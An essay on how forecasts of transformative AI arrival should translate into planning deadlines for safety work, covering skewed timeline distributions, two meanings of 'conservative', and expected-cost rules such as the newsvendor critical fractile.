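# Forecasting and preparing: which assumptions to plan around in existential risk work

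## Forecasts, plans and the disagreement over dates

A forecast is an estimate of how likely each possible outcome is. A planning assumption is the outcome a planner prepares for. The two can differ without either being a mistake. Suppose geologists tell a mayor that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. If a reporter asks what will happen, the mayor should answer that the volcano will probably not erupt. The mayor should still mark evacuation routes and hold drills, because there will be no time for either once an eruption starts.

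The same gap matters in work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Nobody can learn from such a disaster and prepare better for the next one, so people have to prepare while the forecasts are still uncertain. With AI, much of the uncertainty is about dates. Researchers who agree that very capable AI would be dangerous may still disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and the date affects which preparations have time to work.

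### Judging a forecast and judging a plan

A forecast is good if it is accurate. For a yes-or-no event, forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the volcano's true chance of erupting is 20%. Someone who says 20% can expect a score of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16. Someone who rounds down to 0% and says "it won't erupt" can expect 0.20. Someone who says 50%, perhaps to frighten the town into action, can expect 0.25. On average, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe, however many people live under the volcano.

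It makes a big difference to the plan. People usually compare plans by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose preparing costs the town $1 million, and an eruption would do $100 million more damage to an unprepared town than to a prepared one. With a 20% chance of an eruption, doing nothing carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = $20 million, against a certain cost of $1 million. Spending the money is the right decision even though there is an 80% chance that the town won't need the preparations, so a quiet year would not show that the mayor planned badly.

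An eruption would not show that 20% was a bad forecast either. Testing a forecaster takes many predictions, and some of that testing has begun for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. These scores measure accuracy, not preparedness. Whether a government that relied on the superforecasters was badly prepared depends on what it did with their forecasts.

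### One distribution, several dates

A probability distribution assigns a chance to every possible outcome, with the chances adding up to 100%. In discussions of AI, a person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a whole civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), which is also the source of the volcano example, gives some instances of what would count. AI might be capable of taking over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). It might have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world reaches it.

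Several dates can summarize a distribution. The mode is the single most likely date. A quantile is the date by which the event has a stated chance of having happened, such as 10% for the 10th percentile or 50% for the median. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the event falls outside it. "Early arrival" means before the forecaster's median date, and "late arrival" means after it.

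Ord's main example is a probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo published for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress runs away within a few years. In Forethought's reproduction of the distribution, the mode is 2028, but the chance that such AI will have arrived by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

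The peak comes so far before the median because the distribution is skewed. AI of this kind cannot arrive in the past, but unforeseen obstacles could delay it for decades, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then declines slowly. Ord also splits the distribution by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Someone who plans only for the most likely term, January 2029 to January 2033, therefore has a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. This is made up of a 28% chance that the AI arrives before that term starts and a 37% chance that it has not arrived by the time it ends.

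No single date can convey the whole distribution. Quoting the mode hides a 73% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2028. The median is better, but Ord points out that almost everyone who heard "four years" in early 2026 would have understood something like three to five, when Kokotajlo was giving a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years away. Different planners also need different parts of the distribution, which the median alone doesn't provide. A company deciding when its emergency procedures must be ready should care about the early end, around 2027. A university considering a doctoral programme in AI safety wants to know the chance that its first graduates will finish in time to be useful.

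According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, press reports compared Kokotajlo's old mode with a new median as if they were the same kind of number. When a forecast is skewed toward later dates, the median falls later than the mode, so this comparison makes the forecast seem to have moved later even when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The group admits that it had not displayed its new mode or its old medians prominently. Four newspapers also mistook the default prediction on the group's website for Kokotajlo's own, but it was based on the settings of a colleague, Eli Lifland.

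Ord's distribution has the same general shape as Kokotajlo's but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. His median is eight years later, but the two men are forecasting different events. Ord's is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could match the best experts at desk work some time before laboratories, factories and regulators moved fast enough for that rate to double, so someone who expected such a delay could accept both medians. Part of the gap may still be disagreement about speed, but we can't tell how much from the medians alone.

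Something similar happens in public argument. People worried about existential risk often say that AI could transform the world within a few years. Others reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. On Ord's distribution both statements are true, and the Forethought essay suggests that a substantial amount of the apparent disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of much the same curve. (Ord's advice is to plan across the whole range instead of picking a side.)

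Very wide intervals are normal in this field. Ord cites leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval spans at least 50 years. He also cites surveys in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave 80% intervals that stretch from years to centuries, and the expected wait shrank by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI with the general abilities of a human), fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Many people now considered to have long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would have counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT.

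### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The latest dates come from a large standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The institute asked for the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's superforecasters said 2047.

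The phrase "assuming it does happen" is easy to lose when people quote the 2050 figure. An 80% chance that the event happens this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, makes only about 40%. By the same rough arithmetic the chance by 2039 is about 20% and the chance by 2065 about 60%, so the date with an even chance overall lies somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. (The sum is rough because medians taken across a panel don't multiply exactly.)

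The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute had asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already within that range. This is one short-range measure, and it does not show that the 2050 figure is wrong, but the panel was plainly answering before much of the year's evidence had come in.

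The two best-known forecasters at Google DeepMind, both co-founders, expect something much sooner. Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028, then about two years away, at 50%. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

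Demis Hassabis uses a higher bar for AGI than Legg's minimal one. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it two to three years from October 2026. The estimate comes from an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), which gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. Neither report attaches a probability to those years, so a planner can't tell whether they are the middle of a wide distribution or the edges of a narrow one.

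The sharpest change in forecasts that autumn followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They then tried several simple extrapolations and a version of the model restricted to cases that fit METR's estimates. These gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs than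 the best human research team in the world.

All of the authors, including Kokotajlo, now expect that milestone in 2027. They also put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The distribution that Ord discussed gave essentially the same event only a 27% chance by 2028, so it no longer represents Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo had begun revising his forecasts within weeks of Ord's essay, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues wrote their November post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

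Their forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This differs from the volcano case, since a mayor's preparations cannot delay an eruption. The most alarming recent estimate also assumes no slowdown. On that assumption, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Dwarkesh Patel that there is a one-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Many other people revised their dates after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) collected their reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, with a separate section for the many sceptics.

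Different definitions explain only some of this spread. The November forecast sets a higher bar for ability (better than top experts) than the Forecasting Research Institute does (better than nine in ten professionals), yet it gives earlier dates. The institute's conditions on cost and on agreement among the panel would add some delay, and its survey came half a year earlier, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap of two decades.

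Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo discusses this with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median for full automation is 2040. They consider the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make AI research more efficient, the resulting better systems do so again, and the loop runs a long way even with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this high credence. He estimates around a 20% chance that it produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50%. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a sensible plan whichever estimate is right.

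## Two meanings of “conservative”

"Conservative" can describe a forecast that predicts modest change, or a plan that still works if things turn out harder, faster or more dangerous than expected. People often call a late date for advanced AI conservative in the first sense, because it predicts less change in the near future. But a safety team that made no preparations before 2050 would not be conservative in the second sense, because it would be taking a large gamble.

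### The toll bridge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the difference with a toll bridge in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) ("Friendly AI" was his name for AI that helps people and does not harm them). A conservative estimate of the bridge's revenue assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a conservative engineering estimate assumes ten times as many as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

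The owners and the engineers can start from the same forecast, say 10,000 vehicles a day, and adjust it in opposite directions because each group is avoiding the mistake that would be worse for it. The owners assume less traffic because they couldn't repay a loan based on 10,000 tolls a day if only 5,000 vehicles came. If they budget for 5,000 and 10,000 come, they have money left over. The engineers assume more traffic because a bridge that is too weak could collapse with people on it, while an overly strong one only wastes steel.

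The same reasoning works for any uncertain quantity. The planner compares how bad it would be to guess too high with how bad it would be to guess too low, then moves the assumption away from the worse mistake. How far to move it depends on how many times worse that mistake is.

Suppose a team thinks AI will probably arrive around 2040 and wants a safety technique ready in time. If it plans for 2028 and AI arrives in 2040, it has hurried unnecessarily and perhaps done cruder work. If it plans for 2040 and AI arrives in 2028, it has no technique ready. The conservative date for a safety plan can therefore come from an "aggressive" forecast, one that predicts rapid progress. The team can plan around that forecast without believing it, and should still tell anyone who asks that 2040 is more likely.

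Yudkowsky drew up a table that compares conservative assumptions in futurism with those in safety work. A cautious futurist assumes that AI will take months or years to rise from human level to far beyond it, and that someone can always shut down the first version. A cautious safety designer assumes that the rise will take weeks or hours, and that even one unrecoverable mistake along the way is too many. The entries concern this rise, which AI researchers call takeoff, and not the date when it begins, so a person could accept the whole table and still expect AI to arrive late. The separate argument for planning around an early date is that preparations take time and AI may arrive before they are finished.

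Yudkowsky gave two reasons for leaning towards planning for the more powerful AI. The first is that an AI that stays safe even when it can build machines atom by atom would probably also be safe running a city's traffic, but the reverse may not hold. He compared this to a bridge designed for tanks, which a minivan can also cross. The second is that a traffic-control AI could endanger a few million drivers and pedestrians, while a far more powerful AI could affect everyone. By simple arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI should weigh as much as a 100% chance of the traffic controller. (The world had about 6 billion people in 2001, and 0.1% of that is 6 million, close to the few million above.) He didn't fully endorse this arithmetic, but he thought planners should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities.

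The minivan argument is the safer of the two because it doesn't rely on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. But it applies only where preparing for the hard case also prepares people for the easy one.

Yudkowsky warned that a designer can always pick assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. He wasn't sure that any amount of training could give lasting safe goals to an AI that was stupid enough when it started improving itself. He advised overdesigning where it takes little extra effort, and not giving up on it too soon, since it may be easier than expected. He thought it fair, for example, to demand safety methods that work on unusual chips prone to radiation errors, although he expected developers to use more ordinary hardware.

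*Why AI may not foom* draws the opposite lesson from the same difficulty ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). If a fast takeoff might be impossible, it may be best to assume that it is and concentrate on making a slow one safe, because the prospects for a safe fast takeoff look grim. This is a bet on putting effort where it might work, rather than what an engineer would call caution. It could be the right bet if nothing could make a fast takeoff safer.

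### Sharp jumps in intelligence

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) moved from the design of an AI to the strategy of the people trying to make it safe. He called sharp jumps in intelligence the "dominant probability", while admitting that he couldn't calculate this precisely. One reader in an online discussion of the chapter found its case "pretty vague".

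Yudkowsky was more careful in his planning advice than in his forecast. He was unwilling to give narrow confidence intervals, so he required that a strategy not leave people worse off if no sharp jump occurs. He worried more that strategies designed for slow-growing AI could fail catastrophically if there is a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for the world depends mainly on whichever AI first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He therefore concentrated on making the first such AI safe. If progress turned out to be gradual, people could switch to making most AIs safe, and the earlier technical work would still be useful.

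This adds a test to the minivan argument, which is how much of a plan's value remains if the hard case never happens. Research on giving an AI stable goals keeps much of its value if progress is slow. But a country that closed its universities to free up staff for an emergency expected in 2028 would do itself lasting harm if the emergency came in 2045.

People can accept this strategy without sharing Yudkowsky's forecast. *Book review* (2008), on the blog Bayesian Investor, calls some of the chapter's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. But it also says that the argument only requires a first-mover advantage to be important, and that this importance depends only weakly on how fast AI improves.

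A margin can also reduce the forecasting a plan needs. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) described how civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles. They can choose a design they understand, so they don't have to predict the strength of every possible structure. They only have to show that the bridge holds at least 30 tons, not find the exact weight at which it would fail. Similarly, a team that will be ready for AI to arrive any time after 2028 doesn't need to know whether it comes in 2031 or 2044.

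The engineers do need to know what kind of load to expect, because a bridge with a huge margin for heavy trucks can still come down in a high wind. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a similar doubt in a conversation that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published. He understood the wish to be conservative about dangerous possibilities, but he was less convinced by a comparison between AI safety work and defusing a bomb, which he thought assumed too much knowledge of the situation. There might be no bomb, or there might be one that looked very different from what people expected.

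### Sounding normal and being safe

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought that many machine learning researchers were treating a normal-sounding forecast as if it were a safe plan. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) and the comments below it, he separated several habits that people call conservative. A forecaster can be rigorous, checking the evidence and claiming no more than it supports, which may produce a startling prediction if the evidence is startling. A forecaster can also assume without argument that everything will stay familiar. This sounds sober but involves no extra care, and Bensinger calls it "pseudo-conservatism". People also call it conservative to build in a safety margin, which changes the decision but not the forecast.

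Bensinger also points out that nobody needs a safety margin to take a 10% risk seriously. Designers of bridges and cars routinely guard against dangers with a one-in-a-thousand chance or less, which he would call conservative. Someone who acts on their belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is only using their own forecast, with no safety margin added. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance comes to 800 million expected deaths.

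He had in mind people who give AI a real chance of causing disaster but act as if the chance were zero. In a 2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, 48% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10% to an extremely bad long-term outcome from AI, such as human extinction. Only 738 of roughly 4,271 people responded, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part, so the true share could be lower. A lower share would not justify respondents in ignoring a risk they themselves put at 10% or more. Bensinger saw the same inconsistency among followers of Paul Christiano, who in 2018 put the chance of a very fast takeoff at around 30%. They seldom planned for that possibility or explained why they thought the estimate was wrong.

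Bensinger does not argue that AI should be a top priority even if catastrophe is very unlikely, because other powerful technologies and other ways for civilisation to collapse compete for the same attention. This is a sensible retreat from Yudkowsky's 0.1% arithmetic. If a 0.1% chance of disaster is enough to demand major effort, many dangers qualify, and the arithmetic can't be used to choose between them. Like Yudkowsky, though, Bensinger thinks disaster is very likely, and he describes himself as looking for any hope of survival at all. His own forecast therefore makes the rule he defends unnecessary.

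One commenter doubted that a conservative forecaster would ever reach 10%, and expected a much lower number from someone who reasoned that existential catastrophes have never happened before and that new technologies tend to level off. Another replied that a person's 10% should already include any correction for a tendency to exaggerate. That seems right, since a planner who corrects the finished forecast again is counting the same correction twice.

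### A bridge that speeds up its traffic

The doubtful commenter also passed on a common objection to Yudkowsky's bridge analogy, that preparing for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will accelerate its traffic a million times. This is a better objection than saying that no engineer designs for a million times the expected load. Bridges already carry some load, but they don't accelerate cars at all, so no sensible safety margin covers acceleration.

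Bensinger replied that he was addressing people who had no confident objection to nanotechnology. He and others had argued that early human-level AI could soon become vastly smarter than people, and the engineer Eric Drexler had argued that nanotechnology is probably fairly easy to build. Bensinger admitted that these arguments weren't proof, but he thought people should consider the scenario unless they had a specific reason to dismiss it. Another commenter thought the two cases were nothing alike, because engineers have plenty of traffic data and can calculate what happens if heavy trucks stand bumper to bumper in every lane, while nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an AI that hasn't been designed yet.

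The objection works against anyone who uses a safety margin in place of a probability. Someone who has good grounds for thinking this kind of nanotechnology is impossible doesn't have to plan for it, however cautious they are. But being unable to calculate an upper limit is not a reason to think the extreme case has almost no chance, so the question is still how likely it is. The objection has little force against planning for very capable AI to arrive early. Several well-known forecasters already give a substantial chance of that happening within a few years, so preparing for it doesn't require an extreme safety margin.

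### Five decisions

If the cautious assumption depends on which mistake costs more, it should change with the decision.

For a team setting the deadline for a safety technique, the cautious assumption is that AI will arrive early. If the team finishes too soon, it can spend the extra time testing, but if it finishes too late, nobody is protected in the meantime. Setting the deadline at the median arrival date means a 50% chance of being late. Hurrying has a worse downside than a less polished technique if AI changes so much that a technique built for the systems of 2028 is useless on those of 2040. In that case, the team might keep some people on slower, more general methods.

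Founding a research field is different, because a field has to train people before they can contribute much, and that may take ten or fifteen years. A founder who assumes that AI will arrive in three years will conclude that the field can't help in time and won't start it. If AI then takes twenty years, the world will lack the experts the field could have trained. If the founder assumes late arrival and AI comes early, the loss is some money and the founder's time. Late arrival is therefore the cautious assumption, as long as the people involved aren't needed for more urgent work.

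However, it is not a reason for the founder to wait. Bensinger quotes a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that there will never be a fire alarm for human-level AI, a signal so clear that everyone agrees it is time to act. The evidence will be more like smoke under a door, which people can always argue about. A founder who waited for everyone to agree would use up the years that made the field worth starting.

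A scientist who tells the public how soon AI will arrive is making a forecast. Shading the date earlier or later makes the forecast less accurate, so neither direction is cautious. Whether to raise an alarm is a separate decision, which a commenter under Bensinger's post analyzed using invented numbers and a 10% chance of catastrophe. For speakers who care only about their reputation, an alarming statement gains 5 points for attention and loses 5 for looking crazy, which cancel out. It loses another 5 if nothing has happened after five years, and gains only 1 if catastrophe comes, because nobody is left to give them credit. The expected score is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4. Staying calm gains 1 if nothing happens and loses 1 if catastrophe comes, for an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so people guarding their reputations will predict little change.

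The answer reverses if the statement can affect what happens. The commenter supposed that raising the alarm lifts the chance of a serious response from 2% to 2.5%, and that such a response gives a 20% chance of surviving a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. The alarm then adds 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.0001 to humanity's chance of survival, or 800,000 expected lives. The commenter thought the danger of crying wolf was probably secondary, but a modest loss of credibility is enough to outweigh this gain. Suppose the catastrophe doesn't come, and the world later faces another danger with the same 10% chance. If the false alarm has cut the chance of a serious response from 2% to 1.4%, the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.006 × 0.2 = 0.000108, slightly more than the alarm gained. Speakers can reduce this risk by stating the probability along with the warning, so that a decade without a catastrophe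 doesn't make them look wrong.

For a company deciding whether to build faster, it is not cautious to assume that advanced AI will arrive soon, because building faster helps make that true. The company may reason that AI is coming soon anyway, so a careful developer should get there first. The first-mover effect gives this some support, since Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 chapter that someone has to get the first AI right before anyone else builds one to a lower standard. But if the company's rivals were really ten years behind, hurrying would permanently take preparation time away from everyone. Holding back when rivals were close might let a more reckless developer win, which could also be permanent. The choice then depends on how much safer the company's AI would be than its rivals', which the company is badly placed to judge.

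Caution does require the company to assume that its own AI may be powerful and hard to control. A company that cites the dangers of AI as its reason for hurrying can't consistently assume those dangers are small when it releases its own system.

Some plans rely on a long period in which AI is about as capable as people, so that researchers can study it or use it for safety work. The length of this period matters more to these plans than when AI arrives, since AI could arrive in 2045 and still pass through human level in a month. The cautious assumption is that the period will be short, because a plan that needs five years will fail if it gets only five months, whereas a plan made for a short period will still work if the period is long.

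A planner can also try to create the long period. Daniel Kokotajlo proposes this in "Plan A", the subject of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would agree to a verified ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan includes a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks.

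The treaty then has to produce the long period, and several readers doubt that it would. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks that millions of AIs working at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. Another, in a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, objects that the plan does nothing to stop research that might find a fundamentally more efficient way for AI to learn. A cautious version of Plan A would need a way to protect people if the pause fails in its first year.

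The same objector thinks the political will for a slowdown is unlikely to appear suddenly, but still wants a good plan ready in case it does. Planning for good luck is the reverse of a safety margin, but it can be sensible when the cautious assumption leaves nothing useful to do. The loudest critics in Zvi Mowshowitz's collection, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, make the opposite complaint. They think superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so the world should not sacrifice much to slow it down. They object partly to the burden of the safety margin, which is far greater for a treaty between the United States and China than for some extra steel in a bridge.

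The “conservative date” for advanced AI therefore depends on what the date is for. A safety team and the founder of a university department can share a forecast and be equally careful, yet plan for dates twenty years apart.

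## How the cost of being wrong sets the date to plan for

Once a safety team has judged how many times worse it is to be a year late than a year early, it can use a simple rule to convert that ratio into a deadline.

The rule comes from stock-keeping, where the usual example is a newspaper seller who buys papers for 40 cents and sells them for a dollar. Each paper left over loses the seller 40 cents, and each customer who finds the stand empty costs the seller 60 cents of profit. Ordering one more paper is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by 60 cents, is greater than the chance of being stuck with it, multiplied by 40 cents. The two amounts are equal when the stock lasts all day on 60% of days. Economists call this the newsvendor problem and the 60% the critical fractile. It is above 50% because missing a sale costs more than having a paper left over.

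### From a cost ratio to a date

For a deadline, the uncertain quantity is the date when AI arrives. Let d be the date when the team will be ready, and F(d) the chance that AI has arrived by then. L is the loss for each year the team is late, with AI in the world and no protection against it. E is the loss for each year the team is ready too soon, including the money tied up and the upkeep of a technique that nobody needs yet.

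Suppose the team considers putting its deadline back by a year. There is a chance F(d) that AI will already have arrived, in which case the world goes unprotected for another year and the cost rises by L. There is a chance 1 − F(d) that it won't have arrived, in which case the team saves E. The expected cost therefore changes by

L × F(d) − E × (1 − F(d)).

(Strictly, this is the derivative of the expected cost with respect to d, so it is exact only for very short delays.) When d is early, F(d) is small and the result is negative, so waiting pays. When d is late the result is positive, and the team should bring its deadline forward. The expected cost is lowest where the result is zero, which rearranges to

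F(d) = E / (E + L).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this gives 1/2, and the team should plan for the median. If each year of being late does nine times as much harm as each year of being early, it gives 1/10, and the team should plan for the 10th percentile.

Ord's distribution has a median of 2038. If L is 9 and E is 1, moving the deadline from 2038 to 2037 reduces the expected loss from being late by about 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and increases the expected loss from being early by about 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Each further year brings a smaller net gain. By 2029, the chance that AI has already arrived is 10%, so the reduction and the increase are both 0.9 and moving the deadline earlier no longer helps.

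The rule depends only on the ratio of L to E, so a team doesn't have to estimate how bad a disaster would be. It does have to judge how many times worse being late would be than being early. The table applies several ratios to the two distributions in Ord's Forethought essay. The 20% row for Ord uses his remark that he sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years.

| Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Chance of being late at the best deadline | Deadline on Kokotajlo's distribution | Deadline on Ord's distribution |
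|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | After 2050 | About 2126 |
| Equal | 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| 4 times | 20% | 2027 or 2028 | 2031 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2027 | 2029 |

### What an argument about medians can change

The medians, 2030 and 2038, are eight years apart, but the 10th percentiles, 2027 and 2029, are only about two years apart. A team that fears being late nine times as much as being early would plan for the 10th percentile, so it would need to hurry under either forecast. At the late end of the table, the distributions differ by decades. An employer who retrains its staff for jobs that will exist only after advanced AI arrives has good reason to care about that difference, because it pays for every year it is early.

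The two-year gap between the early ends still matters, because it determines whether a project that takes two years can be finished in time. Both distributions date from March 2026, so Kokotajlo's early end of 2027 left about one year to work, and Ord's of 2029 left about three. The medians left about four years and twelve, so Ord's figure is about three times Kokotajlo's in both cases.

Forecasts can also disagree about the early end. By the rough arithmetic used earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A team that considers preparing too late four times as bad as preparing too early would therefore plan for 2039 on the panel's figures, 2031 on Ord's and 2027 or 2028 on Kokotajlo's. The three use different definitions, but a gap of more than ten years is still a real disagreement, and it affects even a very cautious team. People should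 compare the percentile that their decision depends on before arguing about medians.

A deadline based on an early percentile can also need less revision when forecasts change. In November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts earlier. A team that had used the 10th percentile in March to set a deadline of 2027 had little to change, but for a team that had chosen the median of 2030, at least a third of the probability now fell two years or more before its deadline.

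### When being late loses everything

Assigning the same loss to each year that protections are late makes sense for harm that builds up gradually, such as fraud or accidents, but less sense for a takeover. If an AI seizes control before the protections are ready, a team that would have finished the next day has lost as much as a team that needed another ten years.

Let V be the loss if AI arrives before the team is ready, and C(d) the cost of being ready by date d. The team wants the lowest value of

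V × F(d) + C(d).

Waiting makes C(d) smaller, because slower work is cheaper, but it makes F(d) bigger. The best date is where another short delay would add as much expected loss as it saves in cost:

V × f(d) = −C′(d).

Here f(d) is the probability density, roughly the chance of arrival per year around date d, and −C′(d) is the amount saved per year of delay. The deadline now depends on the risk in the coming year, whereas the newsvendor rule uses all the risk built up so far.

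As an invented example, suppose the loss would be $1 billion and the chance of arrival is 5% a year, which is about the rate on Ord's distribution between 2029 and 2031. Preparing costs $800 million divided by the number of years it takes, so being ready in four years costs $200 million. Each year of delay adds 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million of expected loss. At four years, further delay would reduce the cost of preparing at the same rate, so four years is best. The total is then $200 million of expected loss plus $200 million of preparation, or $400 million, compared with $417 million for three years and $410 million for five.

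For a larger loss of $100 billion, the best time falls to about five months, at a cost of $2 billion. For a loss of $10 trillion, it falls to about two weeks, and the cost rises to $20 billion. In this example the best time is inversely proportional to the square root of V, so a large enough loss, which human extinction certainly is, brings the deadline arbitrarily close to today.

Nobody can develop a safety technique in two weeks, however much they spend. The cost formula was a reasonable guess for projects lasting a few years, but it doesn't work for very short ones, because researchers need time to run experiments and find out that their first idea was wrong. If the work takes at least two years at any price, the best deadline is two years from now for every loss above $4 billion.

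There is still a 10% chance that AI arrives within those two years. The team then loses V whatever it does, so this case adds the same amount to the expected loss of every available plan and doesn't affect which plan is best. A researcher who abandons a two-year project because AI might arrive in six months is giving up what the project could achieve if AI arrives later because of a case that the project can't affect.

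"Can't affect" has to mean that no plan would help, though, and not only the plan someone already prefers. A two-year research project is useless if AI arrives in six months, but a company could write and rehearse a shutdown procedure in that time. Each preparation has its own minimum time, so a sensible planner will have several deadlines. (How much work can change each scenario is a further question, since some problems may be hard to solve on any schedule.)

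V should include only the part of the loss that readiness would prevent. If a technique would cut the chance of disaster by only a tenth, V is a tenth of the loss from the disaster, and the case for rushing is correspondingly weaker.

C(d) covers more than money. If the extra staff come from work on preventing engineered pandemics, rushing raises the risk of a pandemic, and C(d) should include that added risk at full weight. Someone who counts the human future in V but only salaries in C(d) will always conclude that everyone should stop all other work. When V and C(d) are measured in the same terms, the best deadline can be later than the earliest possible one, even if the stakes are enormous.

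If the distribution has a peak, the condition for the best date can hold twice, once before the peak and again well after it, and the team has to compare the total cost at each date. In the March figures, Kokotajlo gave 35% to arrival during the next US presidential term and 13% to the term after that, or about 9% and 3% a year. With V at $1 billion, a year's delay costs about $88 million in expected loss during the next term but only about $33 million during the following one. A team that can't finish before the years when AI is most likely to arrive may do better to take its time and do the work properly for the worlds where AI comes late.

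### Lead time and the encryption deadline

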